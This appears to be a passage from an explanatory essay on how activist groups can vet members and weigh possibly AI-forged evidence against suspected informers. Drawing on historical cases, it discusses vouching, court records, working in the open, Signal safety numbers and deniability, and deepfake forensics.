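A rule against accusing people without proof can protect informers as well as loyal members. Brandon Darby, a well-known organiser from Texas, informed for the FBI on activists travelling to protest at the 2008 Republican convention. His friend Scott Crow had mistakenly defended him against earlier suspicions, though Crow was right that rumours can wreck a movement. Synthetic evidence makes such a rule more useful, as long as members do not treat a convincing file as proof by itself.

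A group can instead limit what a suspected member learns, without accusing anyone. Activists in the Climate Camp, which organised protest camps against fossil fuels, kept sensitive information from "Marco Jacobs", an undercover officer whom some of them suspected. But according to Peace News, the small team that chose the camps' locations reportedly included two other undercover officers, Kennedy and "Lynn Watson", whom the activists did not suspect.

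Restricting information works better when the rule applies to everyone in the same position, for example if only the people booking a site know where it is. If it applies to one person, others will notice, and it becomes an accusation that nobody has to justify. Restricting information also tends to exclude newcomers, who have had little time to earn trust. Synthetic evidence does the least damage under a rule for everyone, because members can protect a secret without first deciding whether a denunciation is true.

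### Asking for court papers

Court records can show whether a defendant helped prosecutors. In the United States, prosecutors who want a lighter sentence for a cooperating defendant normally file a motion describing the defendant's "substantial assistance". Supporters of American environmental activists prosecuted for arson in the 2000s read plea agreements to see who had agreed to testify against others, and withdrew support from those who had. In Darby's case, prosecutors gave the defence FBI reports describing an unnamed source who closely resembled him, and he soon admitted his role publicly.

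Prisoners also demand to see each other's court papers, which sometimes leads to violence. A 2016 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the US courts' research agency, found hundreds of reported threats and attacks against people who had cooperated or were thought to have. Some courts therefore add a sealed document to every plea file, so that a seal does not identify cooperators.

Court papers that show no cooperation are weak evidence of loyalty. The hacker Sabu pleaded guilty in August 2011, but the court kept the plea secret until March 2012. People who have never faced charges have no papers to show, and many informers never appear in a case. Statewatch reports that Nick Gratwick, a private spy whom the police had hired to infiltrate campaign groups, went unexposed for years until a court case in October 2025.

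AI can produce a convincing plea agreement in minutes, and Chinese police operators had already forged American county court papers to deceive a platform. But in the US federal system, anyone can open an account, download public filings directly from the court and compare them with an accuser's copy. Court filings are much harder to get in many other countries.

### Vouching and immigration rapid-response networks

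Under a vouching rule, one or more members must vouch for a newcomer. Those members may be sincere and still wrong. Chessum introduced Gibson to Irish activists as the new secretary of the local branch. The activists were very suspicious of him, but the introduction gave him a standing he could not have earned alone. Lisa could have vouched for Kennedy after sharing her life with him for years.

Errors also accumulate as a network grows. Suppose that each introduction is sound 95% of the time. If A brought in B, who brought in C, who brought in D, who brought in E, the chance that all four introductions were sound is

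0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

An infiltrator who gets in can vouch for other infiltrators. Officers have also brought people along to support their cover stories. "Lynn Watson" introduced her activist friends to several supposed boyfriends, most of whom appeared only once or twice.

Requiring an existing member to vouch for each newcomer can shut out recent immigrants and people with no friends in the movement, who may be the people the movement most needs. AI weakens this rule in groups that meet only online, because an AI-run persona can spend months earning an introduction. The rule is harder to defeat if the person vouching must have known the newcomer offline for years.

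Since 2025, American networks that respond to immigration raids have had to decide how strictly to check new members. As raids spread through cities such as Los Angeles, Chicago and Minneapolis, volunteers used encrypted group chats, mostly on Signal, to report agents' locations, send observers and warn neighbours. Some neighbourhoods' chats admitted anybody with the link, while others required an introduction from a member or attendance at a training session. Volunteers who took food to families in hiding needed stricter checks, because they learned the families' home addresses.

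The larger chats were easy to enter. In January 2026 Cam Higby, a conservative commentator, announced he had infiltrated Signal groups in Minneapolis and published material from them. FBI Director Kash Patel then said the bureau had opened an investigation into such chats. Higby gave members of any large chat a reason to wonder who else was reading, although he was neither a police infiltrator nor an informer in the ordinary sense.

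A network that needs thousands of volunteers within days cannot investigate each of them as Big Flame investigated Gibson. Strict vetting would also have excluded immigrants who did not want to give their names. Many networks instead sent trained observers to check whether the reported vehicles and agents were there. This limits the harm from a false alarm, including an AI-made photograph of a raid, but doesn't stop an infiltrator from reading the chat.

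### Working in the open

Poland's Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) tried to make infiltration less useful. Fourteen people founded it in September 1976 to help workers the authorities had beaten, jailed or dismissed after strikes that June. They signed its appeal and published their names, addresses and telephone numbers so that workers could find them. KOR raised money, paid for lawyers and doctors, and published accounts of police abuse.

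KOR's membership was already public, so informers could not expose its members. The same was true of East Germany's Initiative for Peace and Human Rights a decade later. But the underground printers who worked with KOR had to hide their presses, and they still had to decide whom to trust.

Openness did not prevent snitch-jacketing either. In spring 1977, friends of Stanisław Pyjas, a student in Kraków who supported KOR, received anonymous letters portraying him as an informer. They took the letters to the prosecutor instead of turning on him. Pyjas was found dead that May, in circumstances that remain disputed. His close friend Lesław Maleszka helped lead the student protests that followed and was exposed as the informer only in 2001.

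The founders included elderly and distinguished people whom the government was reluctant to imprison. Signing is much riskier for an undocumented migrant, or for a worker who could lose a home along with a job. AI gives the state new ways to exploit openness, because it can imitate a member's voice and style from public speeches and articles. But when a member's work and contacts are well known, more facts are available to contradict a forged confession.

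### Keys, telephone calls and meetings

Encrypted messaging protects a conversation only if each person has the other's real key. An attacker who could swap the keys could read each message before passing it on. Signal therefore gives each pair of users a 60-digit "safety number", which both phones calculate from the two users' keys. If the pair meet and their numbers match, nobody has swapped the keys.

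Edward Snowden used a version of this check in early 2013, when he was still an anonymous source. To be sure he had the right key for the film-maker Laura Poitras, he asked the activist and technologist Micah Lee to post its fingerprint, a short code identifying the key, on Twitter. An attacker would have had to control both the emails and Lee's Twitter account to deceive him.

Ordinary users often fail to compare keys correctly. When Svenja Schröder and colleagues tested Signal with 28 computer science students in 2016, 21 failed. Even a correct comparison cannot show that the other person is an informer, or that police are holding that person's unlocked phone. In 2025 Google reported that Russian-linked hackers had tricked Signal users into linking the hackers' devices to their accounts. A linked device uses the same identity key, so the safety number would not change.

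A broader practice is the *out-of-band check*, confirming a message through a separate channel, as Eldridge Cleaver did in 1970 when he called Oakland about the suspicious letters. A familiar voice on the phone is weaker confirmation now that software can clone voices, particularly if the call comes from the person whose message is in doubt. Calling back on a number obtained long before is safer.

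Meeting in person is the hardest check to fake, but exiles, prisoners and people with some disabilities often cannot do it. Reiprich, for example, could not visit the friends whom East Germany had deported.

Many guides recommend agreeing on a secret word in advance, and in 2024 the FBI gave families this advice to counter voice cloning. The advice is sensible, but there is no well-documented case of an activist group catching an impostor this way. The best-known success with a personal question comes from a company, Ferrari. In 2024 an executive there became suspicious of a caller imitating the chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

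### Why a chat app cannot prove that a screenshot is real

Suppose that Ben shows a group a screenshot of a Signal chat in which Ana appears to offer information to the police, and Ana says she never wrote the message. Signal's designers deliberately made it impossible for the app to prove whether she did, though members may expect it to because Signal is known for strong encryption.

When Ana sends Ben a message *m*, the two phones already share a secret key *k*. Ana's phone uses them to calculate a short code called an authentication tag:

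tag = MAC(*k*, *m*)

Ben's phone does the same calculation. If the tags match, Ben knows the message came from someone with the key. Only he and Ana have the key, and he did not write the message, so Ana did.

The other members cannot reason this way, because Ben has the same key and could write any message and calculate a valid tag for it. The tag would be correct whether Ana wrote the message or Ben forged it, so its likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1. Cryptographers call this property *deniability*. A digital signature lacks it, because Ana would sign with a key that only she held, and anyone could check the signature.

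Deniability is meant to protect people like Ana. If every message carried a signature, an informer could give the police a chat with mathematical proof of who wrote each line. But without signatures, Ana cannot prove that a forged message isn't hers. Signatures alone would not have cleared her either, because she could have written an incriminating message from a different account.

The screenshot does not contain the tag. Ben could have made the screenshot with a spare phone and a renamed contact, and AI could have helped him sound like Ana.

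Members can sometimes check other phones for the message. If it supposedly appeared in a group chat with 20 people, 18 phones besides Ana's and Ben's should have a copy, unless someone deleted it or it was set to disappear. In a private chat there are only two phones, and one belongs to the accuser. A forensic examination of both might find traces of tampering, as one did on Rona Wilson's computer, but an informer could refuse to hand over a phone, and so could a loyal member protecting other people's secrets.

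Some platforms can verify messages in limited cases. Facebook Messenger's encrypted chats carry an extra tag that lets the company confirm a message is genuine when its recipient reports it for abuse. The company uses this for moderation and does not offer it to people disputing a screenshot.

### Sending suspect media to specialists

Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers can submit a recording or video they doubt to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, launched the service in 2023. WITNESS passes each file to volunteer forensic specialists and companies with detection tools. Several experts can examine the same file with different methods, so the result does not depend on a single detector.

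In an early case, Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked recordings as fabrications. The technology magazine Rest of World asked specialists from the force to examine them. They could not reach a firm conclusion about the first recording, which was of poor quality, but judged the second to be authentic. The minister had blamed AI for an apparently genuine recording, so the analysis was useful against the liar's dividend as well as against forgery.

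That case also suggests the problems activists could face. Noise, compression and repeated forwarding remove the details that experts need, and speech in less widely studied languages is harder to analyse because detectors have been trained on fewer examples. A group would also have to send its recording to outsiders, and some members might reasonably refuse if it named other people.

Specialists can assess whether someone altered or generated a recording, but not whether the speaker in a genuine one was under threat, joking, or unknowingly talking to an officer. An inconclusive report, which is likely for a chat screenshot, can leave the accused under suspicion for as long as the group pursues the question.
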